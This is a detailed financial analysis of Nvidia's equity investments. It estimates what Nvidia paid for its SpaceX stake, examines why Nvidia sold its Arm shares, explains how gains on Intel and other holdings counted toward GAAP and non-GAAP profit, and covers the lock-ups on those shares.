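xAI had merged with the social network X, formerly Twitter, in March 2025, and the takeover extended Nvidia's stake to rockets and satellite internet. AI is still the largest part of the business. AI and computing brought in $7.6 billion of SpaceX's $14.6 billion in revenue in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $5.2 billion from Starlink, according to AktienCheck's *SpaceX Aktie Nasdaq100 Gewinner*.

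The conversion can be checked against the SpaceX stake of Tesla, Musk's car company. Tesla agreed in January 2026 to buy $2 billion of xAI's Series E stock, but SpaceX took over xAI before regulators had cleared the purchase. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Tesla's $2 Billion xAI Bet Just Got Folded Into SpaceX* (2026) explains that Tesla received SpaceX shares instead, in March. At $75.46 each, $2 billion buys 26.5 million xAI shares. Multiplying by 0.1433, rounding up to a whole share and then multiplying by five gives 18,990,195 SpaceX shares, exactly the number SpaceX lists for Tesla.

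The same calculation gives too few shares for Nvidia. At the Series E price, $10 billion buys 132.5 million xAI shares, which convert into 94.95 million SpaceX shares. Nvidia reported 122,764,805, or 27.8 million more.

### What Nvidia paid

Nvidia's SpaceX holding corresponds to 171.3 million xAI shares. If Nvidia had bought them all at once for $10 billion, it would have paid $58.36 per share, but xAI sold no series of preferred stock at that price. Buying them all in Series E would have cost $12.9 billion. Nvidia most likely bought some of its xAI stock in earlier rounds, when it was much cheaper.

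Assuming Nvidia spent $10 billion on Series E stock, the table shows what its other 27.8 million SpaceX shares would have cost in each round. The prices are from SpaceX's registration statement.

| Round | Price per xAI share | Equivalent price per SpaceX share | Cost of the other 27.8 million shares | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Series B | $11.97 | $16.71 | $0.5 billion | $10.5 billion |
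| Series C | $21.65 | $30.22 | $0.8 billion | $10.8 billion |
| Series D | $36.56 | $51.03 | $1.4 billion | $11.4 billion |
| Series E | $75.46 | $105.32 | $2.9 billion | $12.9 billion |

Nvidia's accounts set an upper limit on the value it recorded for its SpaceX stake before the shares traded publicly. Nvidia carries most private stakes at cost, writes them down if they lose value and adjusts them when it observes a new price, for example in a later funding round. Once a company's shares trade publicly, Nvidia moves the stake from its non-marketable equity securities to its publicly-held equity securities. Nvidia reported moving $12.323 billion out of its non-marketable equity securities in the quarter that ended on 26 July, compared with $389 million in the previous quarter.

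The 10-Q does not name SpaceX in connection with this transfer. It attributes the transfers "primarily" to investments that had begun trading publicly, so other holdings may account for some of the money. But SpaceX listed during that quarter, and no other new holding on the June Form 13F was nearly as large. Assuming that Nvidia held its whole SpaceX stake among its non-marketable equity securities, the stake's book value just before the listing was therefore at most the $12.323 billion transferred, or $100.38 a share.

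That ceiling makes it very unlikely that Nvidia bought all its xAI shares in Series E. If it had, it would have had $12.9 billion of xAI stock on its books, about $600 million more than it transferred. Write-downs can't explain the difference, because Nvidia recorded only $150 million of impairments and unrealized losses on all its private stakes in the first half of the fiscal year. At least some of the shares must have cost less than the Series E price.

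The $10 billion may also have been Nvidia's total across several rounds. For example, $8.8 billion of Series E stock and $1.2 billion of Series C stock would convert into the right number of shares. Nvidia paid $10 billion if CNBC's source meant the total, but probably $10.5 billion to $11.4 billion if the source meant Series E alone. Neither figure includes the money Nvidia put into the chip-leasing fund, reportedly up to $2 billion, which bought a different asset.

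Nvidia paid between $10 billion and $11.4 billion for its SpaceX stake, which was worth about twice that on 30 June. On the same day, its Intel stake was worth six times what it had cost.

### The listing and the share price

SpaceX went public on 12 June 2026 at $135 a share. The offering raised about $75 billion at first, and nearly $85.7 billion after the banks managing it used their options to buy more stock, according to Barchart's *Nvidia Holds More Than 122 Million Shares of SPCX Stock After Q2*. It was the largest stock-market listing in history. The listing gave Nvidia's stake a daily market price, and Nvidia reported a value for the holding for the first time in its August form.

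The table multiplies the 122,764,805 shares Nvidia held on 30 June by the share price on different dates. The 30 September price is the value Nvidia reported divided by its number of shares.

| Date | SpaceX share price | Value of 122.76 million shares |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2026 (takeover, adjusted for the split) | $105.32 | $12.9 billion |
| 12 June 2026 (offering price) | $135.00 | $16.6 billion |
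| 30 June 2026 | $170.86 | $21.0 billion |
| 5 August 2026 | $106.66 | $13.1 billion |
| 14 August 2026 | $140.00 | $17.2 billion |
| 30 September 2026 | about $151 | $18.5 billion |
| 16 November 2026 | $137.36 | $16.9 billion |

The stake was worth even less on 5 August, nine days before Nvidia filed the form. SpaceX shares traded at $106.66 that day, only about 1% above the price at which Series E investors had received them. Any stock that Nvidia had bought in that January round had therefore gained almost nothing, and only purchases in earlier rounds would have shown a large gain. Világgazdaság's *Az Nvidia 21 milliárd dolláros részesedést jelentett be a SpaceX-ben* (2026), by contrast, describes Nvidia's return on its January investment as enormous.

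Nvidia's $21 billion stake would have been worth $27.7 billion at SpaceX's record high of $225.64 a share. By mid-November, after SpaceX had reported a quarterly profit of $4.4 billion, the stock was less than 2% above its offering price.

Nvidia held 130.5 million SpaceX shares on 30 September, 7.7 million more than in June. The stake was worth $19.7 billion, which made SpaceX the largest position on Nvidia's November form, ahead of Intel.

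### A small share of the company and its votes

Nvidia owned about 0.9% of SpaceX after the listing. SpaceX had 12.54 billion shares on 1 May, counting both classes of common stock and the preferred stock that was about to convert. It raised $85.7 billion, which at the offering price works out to roughly 635 million new shares, for a total of about 13.2 billion.

Even so, Nvidia was the sixth-largest investor in SpaceX, according to FactSet data that Asianet Newsable took from CNBC. The asset managers Baillie Gifford and BlackRock each held about 51 million shares. Világgazdaság, also citing FactSet, reports that Google owns about 7% of SpaceX, but that percentage seems to cover only Class A stock. The 551 million shares held by Alphabet, Google's parent company, were closer to 4% of all SpaceX stock. Nvidia held about 1.6% of the Class A stock.

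The class matters because Class A shares have one vote each and Class B shares have ten. Musk owns nearly all the Class B stock, and he controlled 85.1% of all votes before the listing. Nvidia has about 0.2% of the votes, so its votes against a decision by Musk would make practically no difference. Class B shareholders alone also elect just over half of the board, and removing Musk as chief executive or chairman requires a majority of Class B votes.

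### SpaceX's commitment to Nvidia hardware

In early August, a week before Nvidia filed its form, Musk announced on SpaceX's first earnings call as a public company that it would build its AI data centers exclusively with Nvidia hardware. He said this was because he considered Vera Rubin, the Nvidia generation that follows Blackwell, the best AI computer available. NDTV Profit reports that the commitment covers both training AI models and running them. Shares of AMD, Nvidia's main rival in AI processors, fell 8% after the news, which suggests that investors had expected SpaceX to buy from AMD too.

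Musk also said he expected a "significant allocation" of Vera Rubin processors in 2027. SpaceX will need many of them to meet its plans. Its computing capacity should reach 2 gigawatts of electrical power by the end of 2026, and Musk told investors that it would be closer to 10 gigawatts than to 5 a year later. That would be more than 3.75 times the 2026 capacity.

Tom's Hardware judged Nvidia's investment in SpaceX entirely strategic because of the exclusive commitment. NDTV Profit also saw a strategic link between the shareholding and Nvidia's role as a supplier. But neither reports that Nvidia made exclusivity a condition of investing, or that the shareholding influenced Musk's choice. Nvidia also invested in xAI at least six months before Musk announced the commitment. It may well have hoped for such a commitment, but xAI was already using Nvidia processors on a large scale, including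 those it leased from the Valor fund.

Nvidia's votes can't have given it any leverage over the decision. Its control over the supply of its chips is a more plausible source of influence. A company that plans to expand this quickly has good reason to promise loyalty to a supplier in return for a larger allocation, even if the supplier owns none of its stock. Musk mentioned the expected allocation on the same call, but he did not describe the commitment as that kind of exchange.

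Nvidia's money could also have mattered more than its votes, since its funding helped xAI afford more hardware. Világgazdaság argues that Nvidia's financing has sped up the construction of AI data centers and tied some companies more closely to its technology. The article makes this claim about the industry as a whole and offers no evidence that it explains SpaceX's choice.

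## When did Nvidia sell its Arm shares, and what is known of the reason?

Nvidia sold its last 1.1 million Arm shares between 1 October and 31 December 2025. When the sale became public in February 2026, Nvidia declined to comment, according to *Nvidia sells off stake in Arm* (King, 2026). The reasons given in the press are therefore outsiders' guesses, and most are hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sale of three other holdings in the same quarter.

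### What Arm licenses

Every processor has an instruction set, the basic commands that its software must use. Most smartphones use Arm's instruction set rather than x86. A chip company can license the instruction set alone and design its own processor cores, or license ready-made cores from Arm. Customers pay fees for access to the technology and a royalty on each chip they ship. In the quarter that ended in September 2026, Arm earned $773 million from licensing and $670 million from royalties, according to The Business Times' *Arm’s third-quarter revenue forecast above estimates but investors unimpressed* (2026).

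The CPUs that Nvidia designs for its AI systems use Arm's instruction set. Without a license from Arm, Nvidia would have to buy CPUs from companies such as Intel or redesign its own around a different instruction set.

### The failed takeover

In September 2020, Nvidia agreed to buy all of Arm from SoftBank for $40 billion. SoftBank had paid $32 billion for it in 2016. Data Center Dynamics reports that Nvidia's rising share price at one point lifted the value of the deal to $66 billion.

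Regulators objected because Arm also licenses its designs to Nvidia's rivals. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued to block the deal on 2 December 2021. The FTC (2022) argued that the deal would harm competition in driver-assistance processors, networking processors for data centers and Arm-based CPUs for cloud companies. Nvidia would also have gained access to confidential information that its rivals share with Arm. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) had moved its investigation to a second phase two weeks before the FTC sued (CMA, *NVIDIA / Arm merger inquiry*, 2021).

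Nvidia and SoftBank called off Nvidia's purchase of Arm on 8 February 2022, six months before the FTC's case was due to go to trial. SoftBank Group (2022) announced that it would keep the $1.25 billion Nvidia had paid in advance and that Nvidia would keep a 20-year Arm license. NVIDIA (2022) expected to record a $1.36 billion charge for the failed deal, more than four times the highest quarter-end value of the Arm shares it later owned.

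### A stake of $100 million

SoftBank listed Arm on the Nasdaq in September 2023. Ten of Arm's customers, including Nvidia, expressed interest in buying up to a combined $735 million of the shares, according to Fortune's *Arm is halving its IPO ambitions to $4.87 billion* (2023). The Edge Singapore reported that each would invest between $25 million and $100 million.

Nvidia almost certainly bought the maximum. The offering price was $51 a share, according to Quartz, and Nvidia's first Form 13F to list Arm showed 1,960,784 shares. At that price, they would have cost $99,999,984, and one more share would have taken the total over $100 million. The purchase gave Nvidia about 0.2% of Arm, far too little for the control that regulators had objected to.

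Nvidia disclosed its Arm stake, then worth $147.3 million at the latest year-end price, on 14 February 2024. Turner (2024), in *Nvidia tried and failed to buy Arm for $40 billion in 2020*, reports that Arm's shares rose 2.9% the next day. Shares in SoundHound AI, an audio-recognition company in the same disclosure, jumped 40%, although Nvidia's investment in it had been public since 2017. More than two years before the SpaceX headlines, investors were thus already treating old holdings in Nvidia's filings as new.

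The table follows the Arm stake through every form. The figures up to September 2025 come from 13foresight's *NVIDIA CORP ARM ARM HOLDINGS PLC*.

| Date of holdings | Date filed | Arm shares | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 31 December 2023 | 14 February 2024 | 1,960,784 | $147.3 million |
| 31 March 2024 | 15 May 2024 | 1,960,784 | $245.1 million |
| 30 June 2024 | 14 August 2024 | 1,960,784 | $320.8 million |
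| 30 September 2024 | 14 November 2024 | 1,960,784 | $280.4 million |
| 31 December 2024 | 14 February 2025 | 1,101,249 | $135.9 million |
| 31 March 2025 | 15 May 2025 | 1,101,249 | $117.6 million |
| 30 June 2025 | 14 August 2025 | 1,101,249 | $178.1 million |
| 30 September 2025 | 14 November 2025 | 1,101,249 | $155.8 million |
| 31 December 2025 | 17 February 2026 | 0 | – |
| 31 March 2026 | 15 May 2026 | 0 | – |
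| 30 June 2026 | 14 August 2026 | 0 | – |

### When Nvidia sold, and for how much

Nvidia sold its Arm stake in two parts, a year apart. In the last quarter of 2024 it sold 859,535 shares, or 44% of the stake. Arm's share price was about $143 at the start of that quarter and $123 at the end. At those prices the sale would have raised between $106 million and $123 million, so Nvidia probably recovered what it had paid for the whole stake.

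It sold the remaining 1,101,249 shares in the last quarter of 2025, but the forms don't give the day or the price.

The usual estimate of $140 million for the stake, also used in PC Gamer's *Nvidia dumps its $140 million stake in Arm but licensing deals remain*, is based on Arm's closing price on 17 February 2026, at least six weeks after the sale. MSNBC's *Arm shares edge higher as Nvidia sells entire stake in company* instead gives $155.8 million, the stake's value on 30 September 2025. Arm's share price then peaked at about $183 in November and ended the year at $109, according to Duprey (2026) in *Nvidia’s “Secret Portfolio” Shakeup*. Nvidia therefore received between about $120 million and $200 million for shares that had cost it $56 million.

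The August 2026 form was the third in a row to list no Arm shares, so the "complete exit" in the Tom's Hardware headline referred to a sale that the press had already covered in February.

The headline also put the Arm sale alongside much larger holdings. On 30 June 2026, Nvidia's Intel stake was worth about 190 times the last reported value of its Arm stake, $155.8 million, and its SpaceX stake about 135 times. Arm made up 82% of the total value of the holdings on the form in June 2024, but only 4% by September 2025, mainly because CoreWeave had gone public and become by far the largest holding.

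### Three other sales in the same quarter

Nvidia also sold all its shares in Applied Digital, Recursion and WeRide in the last quarter of 2025. The table compares the value of each stake at the end of 2024 (NVIDIA, 2025) with its last reported value, from the end of September 2025 (preserved by Arkolith). Nvidia sold no listed shares between those dates, so the changes reflect share prices.

| Company | Business | 31 December 2024 | 30 September 2025 | Change |
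|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applied Digital | Data centers for AI | $59.0 million | $177.0 million | +200% |
| Arm | Processor designs | $135.9 million | $155.8 million | +15% |
| Recursion | Drug discovery with AI | $52.1 million | $37.6 million | −28% |
| WeRide | Self-driving vehicles | $24.7 million | $17.2 million | −30% |

The four stakes were worth $388 million in total. Nvidia kept its stakes in the other two companies on its September list, the AI cloud providers CoreWeave and Nebius.

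### The proposed reasons

Duprey suggests that Nvidia's new partnership with Intel made the Arm shares less useful, because Intel will design processors for Nvidia that overlap with what Arm offers. The timing fits, since Nvidia signed the Intel agreement shortly before it sold the shares. But Nvidia had already sold almost half of its Arm stake in late 2024, long before that agreement. The partnership also doesn't explain why Nvidia sold its shares in a drug-discovery company and a maker of self-driving vehicles. Nvidia can hardly have needed the money for its $5 billion investment in Intel, since all four stakes together would have covered less than 8% of it.

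Duprey also mentions Arm's move into making its own chips, which turns a supplier into a competitor. Nvidia knew of this risk well before it sold. In February 2025, Reuters relayed a Financial Times report that Arm would launch a chip that year, with Meta as one of the first customers, and compete directly with licensees such as Nvidia. Nvidia kept its shares for at least seven more months. Arm announced the chip, a data-center processor called the AGI CPU, on 24 March 2026, after Nvidia had sold.

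Competition is also a strange reason to sell Arm in the same quarter that Nvidia became a large shareholder in Intel, which has sold competing data-center processors for decades. The AGI CPU is still a small rival by comparison. Arm expects to sell $2 billion worth over its 2027 and 2028 fiscal years combined, about 2% of Nvidia's revenue in a single quarter of 2026. Arm's announcement included a friendly statement from Jensen Huang (Arm, 2026), though companies often give them as a courtesy. Competition may have made Nvidia more willing to sell the shares, but it doesn't explain the other three sales.

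Duprey attributes the sale of Applied Digital, whose shares rose 238% in 2025, to profit-taking. That could also explain the Arm sale, since Nvidia had bought at $51 a share and sold at more than twice that. It doesn't explain the sales of Recursion and WeRide, which had both lost more than a quarter of their value since the end of 2024. Nvidia's Recursion stake was worth $76 million when Nvidia first disclosed it, twice its value in September 2025.

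Duprey suggests more broadly that Nvidia now prefers companies that build infrastructure to "design specialists" like Arm. But Nvidia also sold its shares in Applied Digital, which builds data centers, and in the same quarter it invested $2 billion in Synopsys, which makes software for designing chips.

PC Gamer raises the possibility that the sale reflects a low opinion of Arm's future, because Nvidia, with annual revenue of more than $130 billion, did not need the $140 million. That amount was less than half a day's revenue. But a holding this small would have made almost no difference to Nvidia even if Arm's share price had doubled, so Nvidia could have sold it without a strong view of Arm.

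The simplest explanation is that Nvidia was selling small, old holdings while it put billions into a few large partnerships. This fits all four sales, including the two at depressed prices, and what Nvidia did a year earlier. According to PortfolioSavvy's history, SoundHound and Serve Robotics, a maker of delivery robots, dropped off Nvidia's list of holdings in the same quarter of 2024 that Nvidia cut its Arm stake.

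The most likely reason is that Nvidia was clearing out small stakes that did little for its business, but the only evidence for this is the pattern of sales. Size can't have been the only criterion, because Nvidia kept its Nebius shares, which were worth about $134 million in September 2025, less than its stake in either Arm or Applied Digital. Nebius buys Nvidia's chips, however, and Nvidia went on to invest another $2 billion in it. A $10.4 million stake in Generate Biomedicines, which uses AI to design drugs much as Recursion does, also appeared on the form for March 2026. This isn't strong evidence against the explanation, because the stake may have been an older private investment that became reportable, like SpaceX.

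### Nvidia still builds on Arm's designs

Nvidia did not need to own Arm shares to use Arm's technology, which was essential to its business. A share gives its owner a vote and a claim on profits, while the right to use the technology comes from a separate contract. In Arm's March 2026 announcement, Huang said the two companies had been partners for nearly two decades, so Nvidia had worked with Arm for some 15 years before it owned any shares.

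PC Gamer points out that Nvidia has both kinds of Arm license and that selling the shares changed neither. One lets Nvidia use ready-made cores designed by Arm, such as the Cortex cores in the GB10 chip that runs the DGX Spark, Nvidia's small AI computer. The other lets Nvidia design its own cores for Arm's instruction set, as it did for its Vera data-center processor.

Nvidia's use of Arm technology has grown since the sale. In November 2026 Arm announced that Nvidia's Vera CPU was generally available on Oracle's cloud and that OpenAI was running it in production, according to the Chinese technology site IT之家's *Arm 2027 财年第二财季营收 14.4 亿美元同比增长 27% 创 Q2 历史新高* (2026). Nvidia's RTX Spark products have expanded the use of Arm's designs in personal computers. The Vera Rubin systems that Musk wants for SpaceX's data centers also use Vera, so those orders should bring Arm royalties.

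## How much of the rise in value counted as Nvidia's profit?

In the first three quarters of its fiscal year 2027, Nvidia recorded gains of $25.5 billion on its stakes in other companies, about 12% of its profit before tax. Its Intel shares alone had gained a similar amount, $25 billion, by 30 June, but this is a coincidence. Nvidia never recorded that Intel gain in full, because it values the shares it owns on the last day of each fiscal quarter, and by 26 July Intel's share price had fallen by about a third since the end of June. By then, Nvidia had probably recorded between $15 billion and $17 billion of pre-tax profit on its Intel shares since buying them.

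### How the rules treat a change in price

US accounting rules, known as generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), require Nvidia to work out the fair value of its shares in listed companies at the end of each quarter. It must count any change since the previous quarter as a gain or loss, even if it has not sold any shares.

Nvidia records the gain under "other income, net", which consists mainly of interest and investment gains. It adds this to its operating income, which is revenue minus the costs of production, research and administration, to get its income before tax. It then subtracts tax to get net income. A rise in Intel's share price therefore increases Nvidia's net income but not its revenue or operating income.

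Falling prices reduce net income in the same way. In the quarter that ended in April 2025, when its holdings were much smaller, Nvidia had a net loss of $175 million on its equity securities, according to its *Form 10-Q* (2026) for the first quarter of fiscal 2027.

Nvidia accounts for its bonds differently from its shares. On 26 July 2026 it owned $34.1 billion of marketable debt securities, nearly all US government debt. Changes in the price of these bonds go into a separate statement of comprehensive income and generally don't affect net income until Nvidia sells. If the same rule applied to shares, none of the gain on Intel would have counted as profit while Nvidia held the stock.

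Private stakes mostly stay at cost until a new funding round or a write-down (an impairment) changes their value. Nvidia adjusts the price from a new round because that round's investors may have better rights. It also considers how volatile the investment is and how long it expects to wait before it can sell.

The value of a stake in a private company can therefore stay the same for months and then jump when that company raises money. In the first half of fiscal 2027, Nvidia recorded $7.5 billion of unrealized gains on private stakes and hardly any losses. The total value of these stakes rose from $22.3 billion to $47.9 billion over the same period, even though SpaceX and other newly listed companies had left the category. The total rose mostly because Nvidia spent $31.0 billion on new stakes.

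### Intel at the end of each fiscal quarter

Nvidia's accounts do not give a separate value for its Intel shares, but a footnote allows an estimate. It gives the value of listed shares under the longest lock-ups, which run until December 2027. Nvidia valued these shares at $4.84 billion on 25 January 2026, $8.86 billion on 26 April and $4.96 billion on 26 July.

The footnote doesn't name a company, but the amounts fit half of Nvidia's Intel shares on the first two dates and a quarter of them on the third, in July. Those fractions imply share prices of about $45, $82.50 and $92. If the July amount also covered half of the shares, Intel's price would have been only $46, which is too low to be consistent with a price of about $102 two weeks later.

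The table applies these prices to all 214.78 million shares.

| Date | Intel share price | Value of the shares | Gain since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 December 2025 (purchase) | $23.28 | $5.0 billion | – |
| 25 January 2026 | about $45 | $9.7 billion | $4.7 billion |
| 26 April 2026 | about $82.50 | $17.7 billion | $8.0 billion |
| 26 July 2026 | about $92 | $19.8 billion | $2.1 billion |

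The first $4.7 billion of the rise counted as profit in fiscal year 2026, which ended on 25 January, and another $8.0 billion counted in the first quarter of fiscal 2027. Intel's shares jumped by up to 25% on 24 April, the last trading day of that quarter, just in time to add as much as $3.5 billion to Nvidia's reported profit for the quarter, though the exact amount may have been lower.

Nvidia's second fiscal quarter included both the peak in Intel's share price and much of its summer fall. Nvidia's Intel shares gained $12.3 billion in value from 26 April to 30 June, then lost $10.2 billion by 26 July. The income statement covers the quarter as a whole, so only the net gain of $2.1 billion counted toward profit.

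These amounts assume that Nvidia kept every share until 26 July. Its form for 30 September listed a quarter fewer shares. If Nvidia sold those shares in July, before most of the fall in price, its recorded gain on them would have been up to $2.5 billion larger. The total gain since the purchase was therefore between $14.8 billion and about $17.3 billion.

The $30 billion value from the Form 13F does not appear on any Nvidia balance sheet. Nvidia's Intel shares were worth about $17.7 billion at the end of the first fiscal quarter and at most $19.8 billion at the end of the second. By the end of the third, on 25 October, Nvidia had only about 161 million shares, assuming it had bought none since September. Those would have been worth $30 billion only at a price of $186 each, and Intel's highest close in 2026 was $140.94.

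### The gains in Nvidia's earnings

The table shows how much all of Nvidia's equity stakes, listed and private, contributed to its profit in each quarter of fiscal 2027. The figures for the first two quarters come from Nvidia's reports. The third-quarter gains and pre-tax income come from AktienCheck, which took them from the company's announcement of 17 November.

| | First quarter (to 26 April) | Second quarter (to 26 July) | Third quarter (to 25 October) |
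|---|---|---|---|
| Operating income | $53.5 billion | $63.7 billion | $77.5 billion |
| Gains on equity securities | $15.9 billion | $7.8 billion | $1.8 billion |
| Income before tax | $69.9 billion | $71.5 billion | $79.0 billion |
| Gains as a share of income before tax | 23% | 11% | 2% |
| Net income, GAAP | $58.3 billion | $59.7 billion | $65.3 billion |
| Net income, non-GAAP | $45.5 billion | $54.0 billion | $64.9 billion |

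The gains were unusually large in the first quarter, when they made up almost 25% of pre-tax income, compared with 4% in the first half of fiscal 2026. By the third quarter of fiscal 2027, their share had fallen to 2%, slightly less than in the same quarter a year earlier.

Listed shares produced most of the first quarter's gains. Nvidia reported $13.4 billion of net unrealized gains on the listed shares it still held at the end of the quarter and $2.6 billion on private stakes. By the estimate above, Intel accounted for about 60% of the listed gains and half of the total.

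In the second quarter, most of the gains came from private stakes, which added $4.9 billion. The listed securities that Nvidia still owned on 26 July gained only $1.5 billion. Even if Nvidia had already sold a quarter of its Intel shares, the rest would have gained about that much, so its other listed holdings together added almost nothing. These two amounts leave out about $1.5 billion of the gains, which probably came from shares that Nvidia sold during the quarter, since the listed figure covers only what it still held.

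The private gains also brought in no cash, and they are harder for outsiders to check. Anyone can value the Intel stake by multiplying the share price by the number of shares Nvidia holds. For a stake in a private company, Nvidia has to judge how similar the newly sold security is to the one it holds and adjust for the differences. It doesn't publish this calculation for each stake.

These gains contributed little to Nvidia's cash. Its cash-flow statement starts with net income, which was $118.0 billion in the first half of fiscal 2027, and then removes items that brought in no cash from the business. The $23.7 billion of equity gains was one of the largest deductions. After that and other adjustments, including a $24.6 billion deduction for the growth in unpaid customer bills, cash from operations was $74.4 billion. The proceeds of any share sales are listed separately, as cash from investing.

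Nvidia had plenty of cash to invest, with $50.3 billion coming in from operations in the first quarter alone. But Tom's Hardware cited net income "approaching $60 billion" as evidence of this, overlooking that about $13 billion of that quarter's net income came from equity gains, after tax.

### GAAP and non-GAAP earnings

Nvidia also publishes non-GAAP earnings, which leave out gains and losses on equity securities, some acquisition costs and a few smaller items. These exclusions made its profit look smaller, although investors often suspect companies of choosing exclusions that make their results look better.

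In the first quarter, the exclusions reduced pre-tax income by $15.7 billion, slightly less than the equity gains because Nvidia also excluded about $0.3 billion of costs. They also reduced the tax charge by $2.9 billion, so non-GAAP net income was $12.8 billion lower than GAAP net income, according to Nvidia (2026). The difference shrank to $5.7 billion in the second quarter and about $0.4 billion in the third.

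Earnings per share followed the same pattern. Nvidia earned $2.39 a share under GAAP in the first quarter, but $1.87 without the excluded items. In the second quarter the two figures were $2.46 and $2.22. The third-quarter figures, which Nvidia announced in November, were almost equal, at $2.70 and $2.68.

The non-GAAP figures are the better guide to how fast Nvidia's business grew. From the first quarter to the second, revenue rose 18%, operating income 19% and non-GAAP net income 18%. GAAP net income rose only 2% because the equity gains had halved. The same thing happened on a smaller scale in the third quarter, when GAAP net income rose 9% and non-GAAP net income 20%.

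Nvidia changed its definition of non-GAAP earnings at the start of fiscal 2027, so comparisons with earlier years need care. The old definition left out the cost of paying employees in stock as well as equity gains. For fiscal 2026, Nvidia reported net income of $120.1 billion under GAAP and $117.0 billion under the old non-GAAP definition. The figures were close because two large adjustments mostly offset each other, with the exclusion of stock pay raising the non-GAAP figure and the exclusion of equity gains lowering it. Now that both versions count stock pay as a cost, nearly all of the difference comes from Nvidia's investments.

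GAAP earnings are still informative, because Nvidia's shareholders are better off when its Intel and SpaceX stakes rise in value. But those gains are little help in predicting how much Nvidia will earn from selling chips in the next quarter, and a fall in the stock market can reverse them.

### From the Form 13F to the balance sheet

Nvidia's Form 13F for 30 June listed shares worth $63.44 billion, while its balance sheet for 26 July showed $42.78 billion in "marketable equity securities". The figures differ because they have different dates and include different securities. Nvidia may also have sold some shares in the four weeks between them.

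The notes to the accounts show how Nvidia arrived at the balance-sheet line. It had $36.93 billion of publicly-held equity securities with a quoted market price, which accountants call Level 1, and $10.81 billion in Level 2, which includes unregistered warrants and preferred stock that it can convert into listed shares. From the total of $47.74 billion, Nvidia subtracted $4.96 billion of Level 1 shares, which it classed as "other assets" because it could not sell them for more than a year. That left the $42.78 billion on the balance-sheet line.

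The table goes from one figure to the other. The Intel amount uses the estimated price of $92 and the full 214.78 million shares.

| Step | Amount |
|---|---|
| Form 13F total, 30 June | $63.44 billion |
| Fall in Intel's share price by 26 July | about −$10.2 billion |
| Other price changes and any sales | about −$16.3 billion |
| Listed shares with a quoted price, 26 July | $36.93 billion |
| Warrants and convertible preferred stock | +$10.81 billion |
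| All publicly-held equity securities | $47.74 billion |
| Shares classed as other assets | −$4.96 billion |
| Marketable equity securities on the balance sheet | $42.78 billion |

Comparing $63.44 billion with $42.78 billion understates how much the listed shares had shrunk, because the balance sheet includes more than $10 billion of warrants and preferred stock that were not on the form. The fairest comparison is with the $36.93 billion of shares that have a quoted price, which was $26.5 billion less than the total on the form.

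Intel's lower price accounts for about $10.2 billion of that difference. SpaceX probably accounts for almost $8 billion more, if its shares were already close to their 5 August price of $106.66. That leaves about $8.5 billion. For price changes alone to account for the remainder, the six smaller holdings, worth $12.5 billion in June, would have had to lose about two-thirds of their value in four weeks.

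A sale more likely explains part of it. Nvidia received $7.2 billion from selling equity securities during the fiscal quarter. The 53.7 million Intel shares missing from the September list would account for about $5 billion at the 26 July price, if Nvidia had sold them by then. The smaller holdings would then have needed to fall by only 28%, which is believable in a month when Intel lost about a third of its value. This split is rough because Nvidia does not publish the July value of each holding.

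On 26 July, Nvidia also held $51.2 billion of non-marketable securities, made up of $47.9 billion in private companies and $3.3 billion in the firms it calls infrastructure financiers. These and its $47.74 billion of publicly held securities make up the $99 billion that Nvidia reported as its total equity investments.

By 25 October the marketable line had risen to $44.2 billion and the non-marketable line to $65.5 billion. Asianet Newsable's *NVIDIA Revenue Doubles in Q3 FY27 Driven by Robust AI Business Gains* (2026) gave their sum, $109.7 billion, as the total of Nvidia's investments in other companies. The true total was probably a few billion dollars higher, because some Intel shares were still under a lock-up of more than a year and so would have been among the other assets.

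The balances also rise when Nvidia buys stakes, so their growth is not the same as profit. The two lines together grew by $15.8 billion in the third quarter, when Nvidia spent $16 billion on equity stakes, according to UA.News' *Nvidia’s private-company stakes rise to $65.5 billion*. Over nine months it spent $58 billion, more than twice the $25.5 billion of gains.

### Was it a windfall?

The $25 billion gain on Nvidia's Intel shares, which a Tom's Hardware headline called a "windfall", had brought in no cash by 30 June, and by 26 July Nvidia had recorded profits equal to only 59% to 69% of it. The gain was also less important to Nvidia than the headline implies. At its second-quarter rate, Nvidia makes $25 billion of operating income in about five weeks. Growth in its main business raised operating income in that quarter by $35.3 billion from a year earlier, which is more than the total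 gain on the Intel shares. In the first half of fiscal 2027, Intel contributed an amount equal to about a tenth of Nvidia's $117.3 billion operating income.

Intel's shares fell 28.6% on 30 October, five days after Nvidia's third quarter ended, so the loss will count against Nvidia's profit for the fourth quarter, which ends on 31 January 2027. The fall cut the value of Nvidia's 161 million Intel shares by $4.2 billion, more than twice the equity gains Nvidia reported for the third quarter. Unless Intel's shares recover by the end of January or Nvidia's other stakes rise enough to offset the loss, Nvidia's GAAP earnings will be lower than its non-GAAP earnings for the first time this fiscal year.

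## Could Nvidia sell the shares, and did it?

Nvidia sold a quarter of its Intel shares before they crashed in October 2026. It most likely sold them in July, for about $5.9 billion, which was more than it had paid for the whole stake. It probably couldn't have sold more Intel shares, because lock-ups covered the rest. Lock-ups also covered at least half of its SpaceX stock.

### The lock-ups

Intel did not mention a lock-up when it summarized the purchase agreement in September 2025. But Nvidia disclosed in its 10-Q for the July quarter that most of its publicly-held equity securities were under one. The last row of the table shows how much Nvidia could sell at the end of each fiscal quarter, after subtracting both groups of locked securities.

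| | 25 January 2026 | 26 April 2026 | 26 July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Publicly-held equity securities | $17.7 billion | $39.1 billion | $47.7 billion |
| Under short-term lock-ups | $10.5 billion | $27.4 billion | $36.9 billion |
| Locked through December 2027 | $4.8 billion | $8.9 billion | $5.0 billion |
| Free to sell | $2.4 billion | $2.8 billion | $5.9 billion |

The December 2027 lock-up almost certainly covers Intel shares, because both its dates and its amounts fit. It was already in place in January 2026, a month after Nvidia received the shares, and it ends two years after the purchase. At $92.32 a share, a quarter of the original stake, or 53,694,158 shares, would be worth the $4.957 billion reported in July. Intel was trading at $96.04 and falling on the morning of 24 July, the last trading day of Nvidia's fiscal quarter, according to International Business Times' *Intel Stock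 Falls 4.18% Friday Despite Strong Earnings Beat* (2026).

The lock-up probably ends in four equal steps, six months apart, starting in late June 2026. On that schedule, the last two releases would come in June and December 2027. In January and April, both were more than a year away, and the long-term lock-up covered half of the Intel shares. By 26 July, only the December 2027 release was still more than a year away, and the long-term lock-up covered a quarter of the shares.

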